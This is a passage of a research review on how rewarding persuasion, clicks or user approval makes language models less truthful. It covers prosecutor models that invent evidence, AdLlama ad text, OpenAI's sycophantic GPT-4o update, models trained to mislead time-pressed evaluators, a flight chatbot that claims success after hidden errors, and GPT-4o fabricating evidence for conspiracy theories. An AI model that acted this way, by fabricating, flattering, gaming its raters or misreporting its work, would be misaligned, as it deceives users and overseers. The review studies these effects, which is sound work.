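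Wei, Desai and colleagues found a much larger effect in a later, separate test, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B as prosecutors, using 1,121 cases from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A larger Qwen model played the juror. In each case the prosecutor made three arguments from a fixed list of evidence, and after each one the juror gave its probability of voting to convict. The reward was the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

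The fixed list makes fabrication easier to identify than in a sales pitch. Francis Smith was tried for killing Thomas Millwood in 1804, during a scare about a ghost in Hammersmith. The list for his trial includes the rumour and a warning to Millwood about his white clothes. One claim that the auditing model flagged as fabricated was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing.

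Training consisted of 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Against a juror who began with a 10% probability of convicting, the untrained Qwen3-8B raised the probability by 37 percentage points, and the trained version raised it by 86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. A stubborn juror seems to have led to more fabrication than an open-minded one. The trained Qwen3-4B made up evidence in nearly every trial when the juror started at 10%, and in 73% of trials when the juror started at 50%.

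The increase in fabrication carried over to settings the models had not been trained on. Wei and colleagues tested them as a seller persuading a buyer to view a house and as a nutritionist advising a patient, and Qwen3-8B's fabrications more than doubled in these settings.

They then estimated something close to the covariance between falsehood and reward. Across 8,800 trials, they recorded which of 42 persuasive strategies each prosecutor used and how convinced the juror was at the end, then adjusted for the strength of the case, the model and the prompt. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and pressing the juror to change belief had some of the strongest associations with how convinced the juror was. Logical argument was also associated with it, so the models had honest ways of earning the reward, but the reward did not distinguish between these and the dishonest ones.

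Part of the increase comes from models misjudging the facts rather than concealing them. Wei and colleagues took fabricated claims from different stages of training and asked the models whether each was true of the case. Fabrications from later stages were easier to recognise, but models from later stages were worse at recognising any given fabrication. They made more mistakes when judging a claim during their own argument than when judging it outside the trial. In the shop simulation by Liang and colleagues, by contrast, a model's internal estimates of the facts seemed to stay more accurate than its reports of them. Reward can therefore increase false statements both by changing what a model asserts and by weakening its ability to tell what the evidence supports.

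Wei and colleagues also tried defining the forbidden strategies in the prompt. This lowered the use of misaligned strategies by 6.2% in one model and 13.8% in the other before training, but the benefit faded as training continued. The models' written reasoning correctly stated what the prompt prohibited, yet their arguments still used it. This is consistent with El and Zou's contests, where the instruction to stay faithful was also weak.

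Longer and more direct optimisation may explain why the effect is so much larger here. El and Zou's models learned from one pass over the winning texts, whereas the prosecutor models were trained repeatedly against the reward itself. The courtroom also had no defence lawyer to challenge made-up facts, and the same large Qwen model was both the juror and the auditor that flagged fabrications. Its weaknesses could therefore have affected both the reward and the number of fabrications counted.

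Another test, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), found no clear effect. Fifty steps of reinforcement learning towards a business's interests raised the rate of deception by 2 percentage points, and training towards honesty lowered it by 2, but neither change was statistically significant. The training was half as long as the prosecutors', so this is weak evidence that the effect is absent, but it shows that rewarding business success need not cause a rapid rise in lying.

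### AdLlama, a model trained on Facebook clicks

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that learned from real people. It worked inside Text Generation, a feature of the tool businesses use to create advertisements on Meta's platforms. The advertiser types a text, such as an invitation to visit a bookshop, and the model suggests variations. The advertiser can ignore them, edit them or choose up to five versions to run. Meta's delivery system then favours the versions that perform best, which adds another round of selection by audience response.

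An advertisement's click-through rate depends on its picture and audience, among other things, as well as its wording. To isolate the effect of the text, Jiang and colleagues used an older feature that lets advertisers test several human-written texts with everything else held constant. They kept English texts that users had seen at least 2,000 times and formed about 7 million pairs, marking the text with the higher click-through rate in each pair as preferred.

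They chose pairs because a model trained to predict click-through rates directly was worse at ranking similar texts. Their reward model r gives a score to a variation y of an original text x. It assumes that the probability of y₁ performing better than y₂ is

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the first score rises further above the second. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded winners as probable as possible.

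The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of the pairs it had not been trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a small edge can be useful over millions of suggestions. Some of the errors probably reflect chance in the data. A text with a 3% click-through rate gets about 60 clicks from 2,000 views, give or take 8 by chance, so the recorded winner of a close pair is sometimes the weaker text.

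Jiang and colleagues then trained the writing model, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β KL − α length(y)

The KL term is the usual penalty for moving away from the earlier model, and the length term counteracts the model's tendency to write ever longer advertisements. No term depends on whether the text is true.

The reward model scores an ad's wording but cannot check its claims against the business. If the original text invites people to a bookshop and a variation adds a half-price sale, the variation's score depends on how well similar wording has drawn clicks elsewhere, whether or not the sale exists. Jiang and colleagues did not examine whether false claims score higher, which depends on Facebook's click data.

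The proxy did fail in a different way. After a certain amount of training, the score kept rising while the text became irrelevant or repetitive. To choose a version from before that point, the researchers used a small set of human preferences and a second reward model trained on different data. These checks can catch bad writing, but a well-written false offer could pass both.

### Clicks without a measure of truth

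Meta's A/B test ran for ten weeks, from 16 February to 25 April 2024, with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. About half received AdLlama, and the rest received a model trained only to imitate a curated set of advertisements. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations.

AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7% in relative terms, from about 3.1% to 3.3% (p = 0.0296). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 13% for this increase, so the evidence for an improvement is moderate and its size is uncertain. Without adjustment for differences between advertisers, the rates were 3.04% and 3.44%. The number of ad views did not clearly change, which suggests that the additional clicks came from more clicks per view.

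This 6.7% is a relative increase in real clicks, while El and Zou's 6.3% is how far, in percentage points, a win rate in forced choices exceeded 50%. The two figures should not be compared as if they measured the same thing.

Jiang and colleagues counted clicks, views, advertisements and variations, but did not measure truthfulness. The limitations they list include creativity, obedience to an advertiser's instructions and the variety of advertisements on the platform, but not accuracy. They come closest to discussing accuracy when they remark that the machine-written examples used to train the earlier imitation models had "higher hallucination rates" than those written by people. They give no rates and no corresponding figure for AdLlama.

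AdLlama's record on false claims is therefore unknown, but three things suggest that it differs from the simulations. Its reward came from texts that human advertisers had written and were willing to publish. The KL penalty kept it close to a model trained on curated examples. An advertiser also had to approve each suggestion and would usually know whether the bookshop had a sale on.

That last safeguard depends on how carefully advertisers read the suggestions and whether they object to what they find. Advertisers with AdLlama created an average of 19.9 variations, compared with 16.8 in the other group, an increase of 18.5%. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of satisfaction. Advertisers may have created more variations because the suggestions were better or because they were readier to accept them, and the count doesn't show how carefully they checked each one.

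Clicks are also a proxy for what most of these advertisers want. Jiang and colleagues say they would rather have used purchases, but purchases are so rare that the signal is much noisier. If an exaggeration brought people to a shop's website and disappointed them there, their clicks would still count in favour of the text.

AdLlama's training loop ran only once, using past advertisements. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of machine-written advertisements back into later training, which would let the model discover styles that no human advertiser had tried and build on the successful ones in the next round.

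### Ad-writing systems since AdLlama

Meta has continued to develop the feature. *Improving Meta Generative Ad Text Using Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 talk at QCon San Francisco, covered how AdLlama's training method was applied to Facebook's ad text system. According to Meta's developer guide, *Ads and Commerce*, text variations can draw on the advertiser's original wording, previous advertisements and business Page. Those sources could supply facts as well as style. PPC Land, a trade publication, reported in June 2026 that Meta was extending its text generator to words inside images, with suggestions that use past advertising performance. It is unclear whether the current system uses past performance in training, as AdLlama did, or as information in the prompt.

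ContentGrip's *Meta AI ad gains meet a bigger infrastructure bill* reports that Meta's advertising revenue was US$59.4 billion in the quarter to June 2026, and that Advantage+, its line of automated advertising products, had an annual run rate of US$75 billion. These sums cover much more than generated text, so they show the incentive to improve such systems but not how many advertisements a model wrote.

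Other developers use broader rewards. *RELATE* (2026) describes a system that rewards an ad-writing model for predicted conversions, creative quality and diversity. Conversions are closer than clicks to what a seller wants, but a sale to a deceived buyer still counts as a conversion. The diversity reward encourages the model to explore different texts, which is commercially useful because people respond less to an advertisement they have seen repeatedly.

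*Interactor* (2026) comes closest to rewarding accuracy. It trains a model to write descriptions for search advertisements, and the rewards include predicted clicks and the description's agreement with the landing page, the page that opens when someone clicks. The click predictor was trained on logs from a working search-advertising system and uses information about both the user and the text. In tests, it scored a clicked advertisement above an unclicked one more than 70% of the time. A separate language model uses written criteria to judge agreement with the landing page, and it agreed with human annotators on more than 80% of 200 examples.

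Such a check discourages the model from inventing a material or discount that would have drawn clicks. The judge is wrong on up to a fifth of examples, so some inventions could still get through. The check also treats the landing page as true, so an advertisement that repeats a false claim from the seller's website would pass.

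## Chatbots rewarded for pleasing their users

Companies train chatbots partly on signs that users are pleased, because approval is easier to measure than whether an answer is true. This can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

### How approval becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers pay raters to compare or score a model's answers and train the reward model on those judgments. Some developers also train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users. Before releasing a new version, they may run an A/B test on a small group of users and look at ratings and usage. The results influence which version the public gets, so the test also selects models by how users respond, though it doesn't change the model itself.

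Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities. R* is whether an answer is correct, R_human is whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and R_train is the automatic score used in training, which imitates R_human. Training raises R_train, but this makes answers more accurate only if the score reflects people's judgement and their judgement reflects whether the answer is correct.

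Even honest raters can reward falsehoods, because people like agreement. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that people and reward models often prefer well-written sycophantic answers. A person who holds a false belief may also mark a correction as a mistake.

Users usually rate a chatbot's answer before they see its consequences. A shopper who asks whether a television plays 3D films may rate the answer at once and learn only at home that it was wrong. Users also often can't see what a system did on their behalf. Williams and colleagues found that their flight-booking chatbot earned better ratings by claiming success after a hidden error. Their models also learned to single out susceptible users.

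### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how approval misled the company when it updated ChatGPT, which 500 million people then used each week. On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

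The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how an added reward can do this. Suppose training scores each answer by

λ × approval + (1 − λ) × primary signal

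where λ is the weight on approval. Suppose also that an answer endorsing a user's mistake scores 0.10 higher on approval than an answer correcting it, and 0.05 lower on the primary signal. Endorsing the mistake then earns more in total when 0.10λ > 0.05(1 − λ), which means when λ is above 1/3. Raising λ from 0.3 to 0.4 reverses what the model learns from such questions, although the two signals themselves stay the same.

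OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. Its automated tests gave good results, but none of the ones used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users who tried the update in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results. Since the A/B test also measured approval, it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to win approval in the wrong way.

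After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or personality even when A/B tests look good, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and announcing even subtle updates. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it was revising its use of feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. OpenAI made these plans within days of the rollback, and it did not propose in either statement to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

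The case shows that user approval can favour a worse model in a deployed product, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how ChatGPT used fresher data and memory (information it keeps about a user), and OpenAI says that memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases. OpenAI published no count of false statements before and after the update.

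### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen and colleagues measured that missing quantity in an experiment with human judges. In one task, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters answered questions about long passages by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. They trained it separately with two reward models, a task-specific one that learned from people's judgments of such arguments, made without a time limit, and a general one that learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots.

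In the other task, a coding model of similar size wrote Python programs. There were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the model received a reward when its program passed each problem's two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests in a pilot study.

Wen and colleagues then recruited 35 freelancers to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer or ten minutes for each program, and they earned more for correct judgments. They did not know whether the model had produced the work before or after training.

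| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 pp | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 pp | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 pp | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved in any of the three. Evaluators did worse than chance when judging the model trained on the task-specific reward, since guessing between two answers gives an error rate of 50%.

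The models had invented evidence before training too, but it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing and the arguments were more consistent. Some incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. Incorrect programs also tended to be harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on their tests.

Wen and colleagues call the effect "U-Sophistry", with the U for "unintended", because nothing in the prompts, data or rewards was designed to make the models mislead anyone. They also tested a detector that had almost perfectly identified deliberately planted sabotage in another model, but it did little better than guessing on their own models.

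The strict time limits probably made the evaluators easier to fool, and the models were small even for 2024. But the evaluators had experience in reading or programming and a financial incentive to judge correctly, while a user rating a chatbot's answer may spend less time on it and know less about the subject.

### Satisfied shoppers and worse purchases

Liang and colleagues' virtual shop shows how seeking such approval can harm buyers. The assistant had information about each product, while the user could see only the price. One test used equal numbers of products that had the feature a user wanted, lacked it, or came with no information about it. Training the assistant for immediate user satisfaction lowered the share of answers that matched its information from 71% to 44%. Accuracy improved only for products that had the feature, where correct answers rose from 87.5% to 97.8%.

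Satisfaction still rose after training. More than 80% of responses received the top rating, an increase of 48%. The Bullshit Index, which measures indifference to truth on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.29.

Liang and colleagues also counted paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. An assistant palters if it mentions an investment fund's strong past returns but not its high risks. Paltering rose by 57.8% in the shop, and claims without evidence rose by 55.6%. Before training, both did similar damage to the quality of users' decisions. After training, the harm associated with paltering nearly doubled while that associated with unsupported claims hardly changed, so checking only for false statements would miss the more harmful behaviour.

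These large increases come from a setting where the user had to rely on the assistant. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, paltering and unsupported claims rose by only 8–9%, and on political questions by about 4%. The counts came from another language model, whose judgments matched those of the majority of human judges 70–90% of the time, but the human judges often disagreed with one another about what counted.

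### Pleasing habits learned without ratings

Training can make a model less truthful even when it involves no ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to make them warmer without changing their meaning or factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

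The warm models' error rate averaged 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. (The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is above all of these averages and presumably describes particular models or conditions.) The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

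As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates changed little or fell, by up to 13 points, so fine-tuning by itself did not cause the loss of accuracy. A developer who relied on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics could miss that loss, because the warm models scored about as well on them as the originals. The exception was the smallest model, which did worse on general knowledge.

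The rewritten replies were meant to be as accurate as the originals, and the researchers checked a sample of 50. If the replies were equally accurate, the training did not work by selecting false examples. In the Price equation, this would be a change in transmission rather than selection, because the models became less accurate as they learned a style. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in the human conversations that models learn from. It is uncertain how far the result applies to commercial chatbots, whose developers may use more sophisticated training.

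Yang and colleagues traced ordinary sycophancy through the training of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Developers usually pre-train such models on large amounts of text, fine-tune them on example answers, and then do preference training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Yang and colleagues tested after each stage whether the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions and protected users' self-image when giving advice.

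After learning from example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Their scores on the advice test rose from 41–53% before the example answers to 75–84% after them. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may matter more than users' preferences. This weakens the common claim that approval training is the main cause of sycophancy, but approval can also influence the example answers used in training. OpenAI takes its example answers from people or existing models, and those models may already have learned to please their users. The three open models also learned preferences from fixed datasets, so the finding doesn't cover what happens when a company adds live feedback from its users, as OpenAI did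 with GPT-4o.

### Current chatbots and their users

Chatbots still give way to suggestions in recent tests. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* reports the accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude on 200 diagnostic cases. With neutral prompts, they were right in 54–65% of cases. Accuracy fell to 39–53% when the prompt included a misleading cue, and to 29–40% when it included an authoritative one.

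Such a fall does not necessarily show flattery, because an expert's opinion is normally evidence, and a chatbot that gives it weight may be reasoning sensibly. The same caution applies to a result cited in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), where asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers across ten models. Measured sycophancy also changes substantially when the user's view is phrased as a question instead of an assertion, and researchers often rely on automated judges that nobody has compared with human perceptions.

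Most of the evidence on users comes from personal advice. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research in which AI systems endorsed users' actions more often than people did, even when the behaviour was unsafe or unethical. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured how such endorsement affects people in conflicts with others. In one experiment, sycophantic replies raised people's rated belief that they were in the right by 2.1 points and lowered their stated likelihood of repairing the relationship by 1.4 points. In another, the changes were about 1.0 and 0.5 points.

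People also rated the sycophantic replies 0.6 points higher in quality and their own likelihood of returning 0.8 points higher. Sycophancy and approval therefore had positive covariance, so a developer selecting for either ratings or return visits would get more sycophancy. The figure for returning reflects what people said they would do, not what they later did. A one-sided view of a quarrel is also harder to call false than a wrong diagnosis.

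Yang and colleagues list further experiments in which sycophantic chatbots misled novices solving problems and made people's attitudes more extreme and overconfident. They also mention lawsuits against OpenAI that followed cases of reinforced delusions, suicide and a murder-suicide. The claims in these lawsuits are allegations, and they can't show how common such harm is.

Flattery is only one form of influence in ordinary conversations. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasive techniques in chatbots' replies to people who had only asked for information or advice. They turned 40 Reddit posts about education, mental health, marketing and politics into questions. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, discussed these questions with simulated users who replied in 15 styles. The 6,000 conversations included a comparison set in which the chatbots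 were told to persuade.

Without those instructions, 7,654 of 7,657 chatbot replies still contained at least one technique, compared with 63% of 372 popular Reddit comments on the same posts. Logical appeal was the most common, appearing in 69% of chatbot replies and 23% of the comments. Encouragement appeared in 53% of chatbot replies in conversations about mental health, compared with 20% of chatbot replies overall.

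The near-universal figure partly reflects a broad definition, which counts giving reasons for an answer as a logical appeal, something any good explanation does. The model that labelled the techniques was also imprecise, since only about 58% of its labels for a test set of chatbot replies matched those of human experts. Poungpeth and colleagues did not check whether the replies were true or whether they changed anyone's mind. But their audit suggests that a false claim in a chatbot's reply will often come with reasons that make it sound credible, even when nobody has asked the chatbot to persuade.

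### When approval makes a model more accurate

Developers still use approval training because it also makes models more useful. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users are likely to give one to an answer that ignores the question or contains an obvious mistake. According to research that Yang and colleagues cite, truthfulness is what people most often ask of AI.

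Approval also tends to go with correctness. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, human ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with actual correctness. On most questions, the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested gave corrections of a user's mistake a higher average score than endorsements of it. During preference training, two of the three models that Yang and colleagues followed became less likely to abandon a correct answer. The rate fell from 53.4% to 48.0% in one and from 50.9% to 45.1% in the other.

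Whether approval improves accuracy depends largely on what raters can check before they rate. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead of apparent correctness, their models gave more correct answers, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The training method was the same, so the flaw lay in the reward. Raters who can run a program on difficult cases, or who already know the answer, reward something close to correctness, whereas a shopper who sees only the price rewards good news. Collecting ratings after the outcome is known would narrow the gap between approval and accuracy.

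The effect of rewarding user approval also depends on the weight of the other rewards. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o's primary reward had restrained sycophancy until the April update weakened that reward's influence. Rewarding approval can therefore be safe at one weight and unsafe at a slightly higher one, and developers may not know where the threshold lies unless they measure sycophancy directly.

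Rewarding correct answers may not stop a chatbot from simply agreeing with its users on questions that have no correct answer. OLMo 3, one of the models Yang and colleagues compared, had a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as in mathematics. It agreed with users' opinions on philosophy, politics and language technology 81.8% of the time before that stage and 93.5% of the time after it.

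## Persuasive conversations and the accuracy of what the AI says

A sycophantic chatbot mostly reinforces what its users already think, but chatbots can also be used to change people's minds about a policy, a conspiracy theory or which book to buy. Since late 2024, researchers have had chatbots argue with thousands of people and have checked the accuracy of the chatbots' claims. These experiments measure persuasion in real people, whereas the sales, election and courtroom tests relied mostly on simulated audiences.

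### Nineteen models and 707 political issues

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest of these projects. Its three studies had 76,977 participants in the UK and covered 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political stance from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the average final rating of participants who had these conversations minus the average in a control group that had none, in percentage points.

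A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word text by the same model. A month later, roughly two-fifths of the conversation's effect remained.

For each conversation, the researchers gave the model one of eight instructions, chosen at random. One was simply to be as persuasive as it could. Others specified a strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or presenting plenty of high-quality facts and evidence.

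They also trained a reward model by fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's opinion, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect, a method called best-of-n selection. The score did not depend on whether a reply was true.

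Hackenburg and colleagues found that selecting replies by this score raised the persuasive effect of two open Llama models by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3. For models that companies such as OpenAI and xAI had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.6 points from a baseline of 9.8, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for selection to make much difference. Fine-tuning the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no clear effect on persuasion. Giving models information about the listener added just 0.4 points.

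### More claims, and more false ones

The instruction to present facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the bare instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to moral values did worse than the bare instruction.

Hackenburg and colleagues explain much of this by information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the strength of the relationship is uncertain. Over all the experimental conditions, they attributed 44% of the variation in persuasion to information density, or 75% among the large developers' models.

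A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated 466,769 claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of the claims did. On a sample of 198 messages, the automatic ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

The most persuasive conditions tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. With the same instruction, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.

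The instruction asked for high-quality facts, not falsehoods, but it led GPT-4o to make more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. If the figures were exactly 25 and 10, a conversation would have gone from about 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate claims to about 15.5 accurate and 9.5 inaccurate ones, so only about half of the 15 additional claims would have been accurate. Presumably, a model has a limited number of well-supported facts about a topic such as a housing policy, and when it has to keep producing more, it makes claims with less evidence.

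A change in OpenAI's training had a similar result. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues assume the two versions are the same size, so they attribute the difference to later training, whose details are not public.

Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points. This is the selection effect from the covariance formula, measured with human subjects. The replies predicted to be most persuasive had a slightly larger share of inaccurate claims. The relationship was weak, since choosing among 12 candidates could have lowered accuracy much further if inaccurate replies had consistently scored higher. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, by contrast, raised the Llama models' accuracy by 4.9 points. Many of those conversations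 came from GPT-4o, so the Llama models may have learned from a more accurate model.

Hackenburg and colleagues selected the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, based on the language model, instructions and training behind each one. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 points in the average condition. They contained an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% in the average condition. (The 16.0% is lower than the 19% for all claims, probably because it weights short and long conversations equally.) A person in one of the most persuasive conversations therefore read six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

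### Do false claims persuade better than true ones?

The inaccurate claims may have helped persuade people, or they may simply have come with the larger number of claims. To find out, Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information and compared it with the same model given the usual instruction to use facts. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, while persuasion fell by 0.7 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. If fabrication made the model much more persuasive, persuasion should have risen.

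This test is weaker than it seems, because telling the model to fabricate barely changed its accuracy. If each conversation contains 20 claims, a 2.5-point rise in the share that are false adds only one false claim every two conversations. At that rate, the effect of even an unusually persuasive falsehood would be hard to detect.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared the average results of all their experimental conditions, using a regression of the form

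attitude change = a + b × (all claims) + c × (inaccurate claims)

In this equation, each accurate claim adds b to the change in attitude, and each inaccurate claim adds b + c. None of the three studies gave a value of c significantly above zero, so they provide no evidence that inaccurate claims persuaded better than accurate ones. Inaccurate claims may still have persuaded, because they would have no effect only if c were equal to −b. If c is zero, a false claim persuades listeners as much as a true one, and a model can become more persuasive by adding either.

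The evidence suggests that falsehood is a by-product of optimising for persuasion. Selection for persuasion favours conversations with many claims, and the additional claims tend to be less accurate. On Artiga and Paternotte's functional account, such falsehoods are closer to error than to deception, because the claims would have persuaded just as well if true. The falsehoods still fit Frankfurt's description of speech that is indifferent to truth.

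If the falsehoods are a by-product of optimising for persuasion, a developer can build a persuasive model without them, as long as there are enough true claims about the subject to replace them.

### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) added human persuaders as a comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people without telling them whether they were writing to a person or an AI. In the political conversations, the researchers instructed six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade by providing information. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

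The AI was 8.2 points more persuasive than the ordinary workers, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers and 4.6 points more than the debaters. In a separate test with real money, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

The researchers then tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters and by limiting the AI. They let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. These debaters still finished 4.1 points behind. The AI normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater needed 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its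 lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor if only true claims persuaded people. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, which corresponds to c = 0 in the equation above.

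Participants seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. A system that learns from such reactions would get almost no information about accuracy.

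The number of claims can't fully explain the AI's advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues' figures for coaching imply that the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, while the slowed AI made about 12 and persuaded no better. If going from 4.6 to 12 claims had increased persuasion as much, in proportion, as going from 12 to 37, the slowed AI should have led by three to four points. Speed and length may matter in their own right, because long, instant replies give a reader less opportunity to think of objections.

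Strong persuasion does not always come with poor accuracy. Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

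### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Other persuasion experiments have found few false claims. In a three-country study published in *Nature* in 2025, Lin and colleagues reported that conversations with AI could shift voters' preferences. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, cite that study among the work that found little evidence of falsehoods in what the AI said. Their own experiments gave models a case that was harder to argue honestly, because true evidence for a false conspiracy theory is scarcer than true evidence for either side of an ordinary policy debate.

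The participants were 3,996 Americans who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people whose rating was between 25 and 75 took part. A model then argued for or against the theory in a conversation that typically lasted five to ten minutes. In three of the four experiments, the model was allowed to invent evidence. An automatic fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

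The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o trained further to remove its safeguards. It raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when arguing against one. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, which has its safeguards in place, and it raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. Neither experiment showed a significant difference between the two directions. However, very large changes were more often towards scepticism. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one.

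One participant was initially 49% confident that the government uses "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly released from aircraft, to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, the participant was 99% confident. Another copy of the model then corrected the false claims in a second conversation, and the participant's confidence fell to 10%. On average, these corrections also left people slightly less convinced than they had been at the start.

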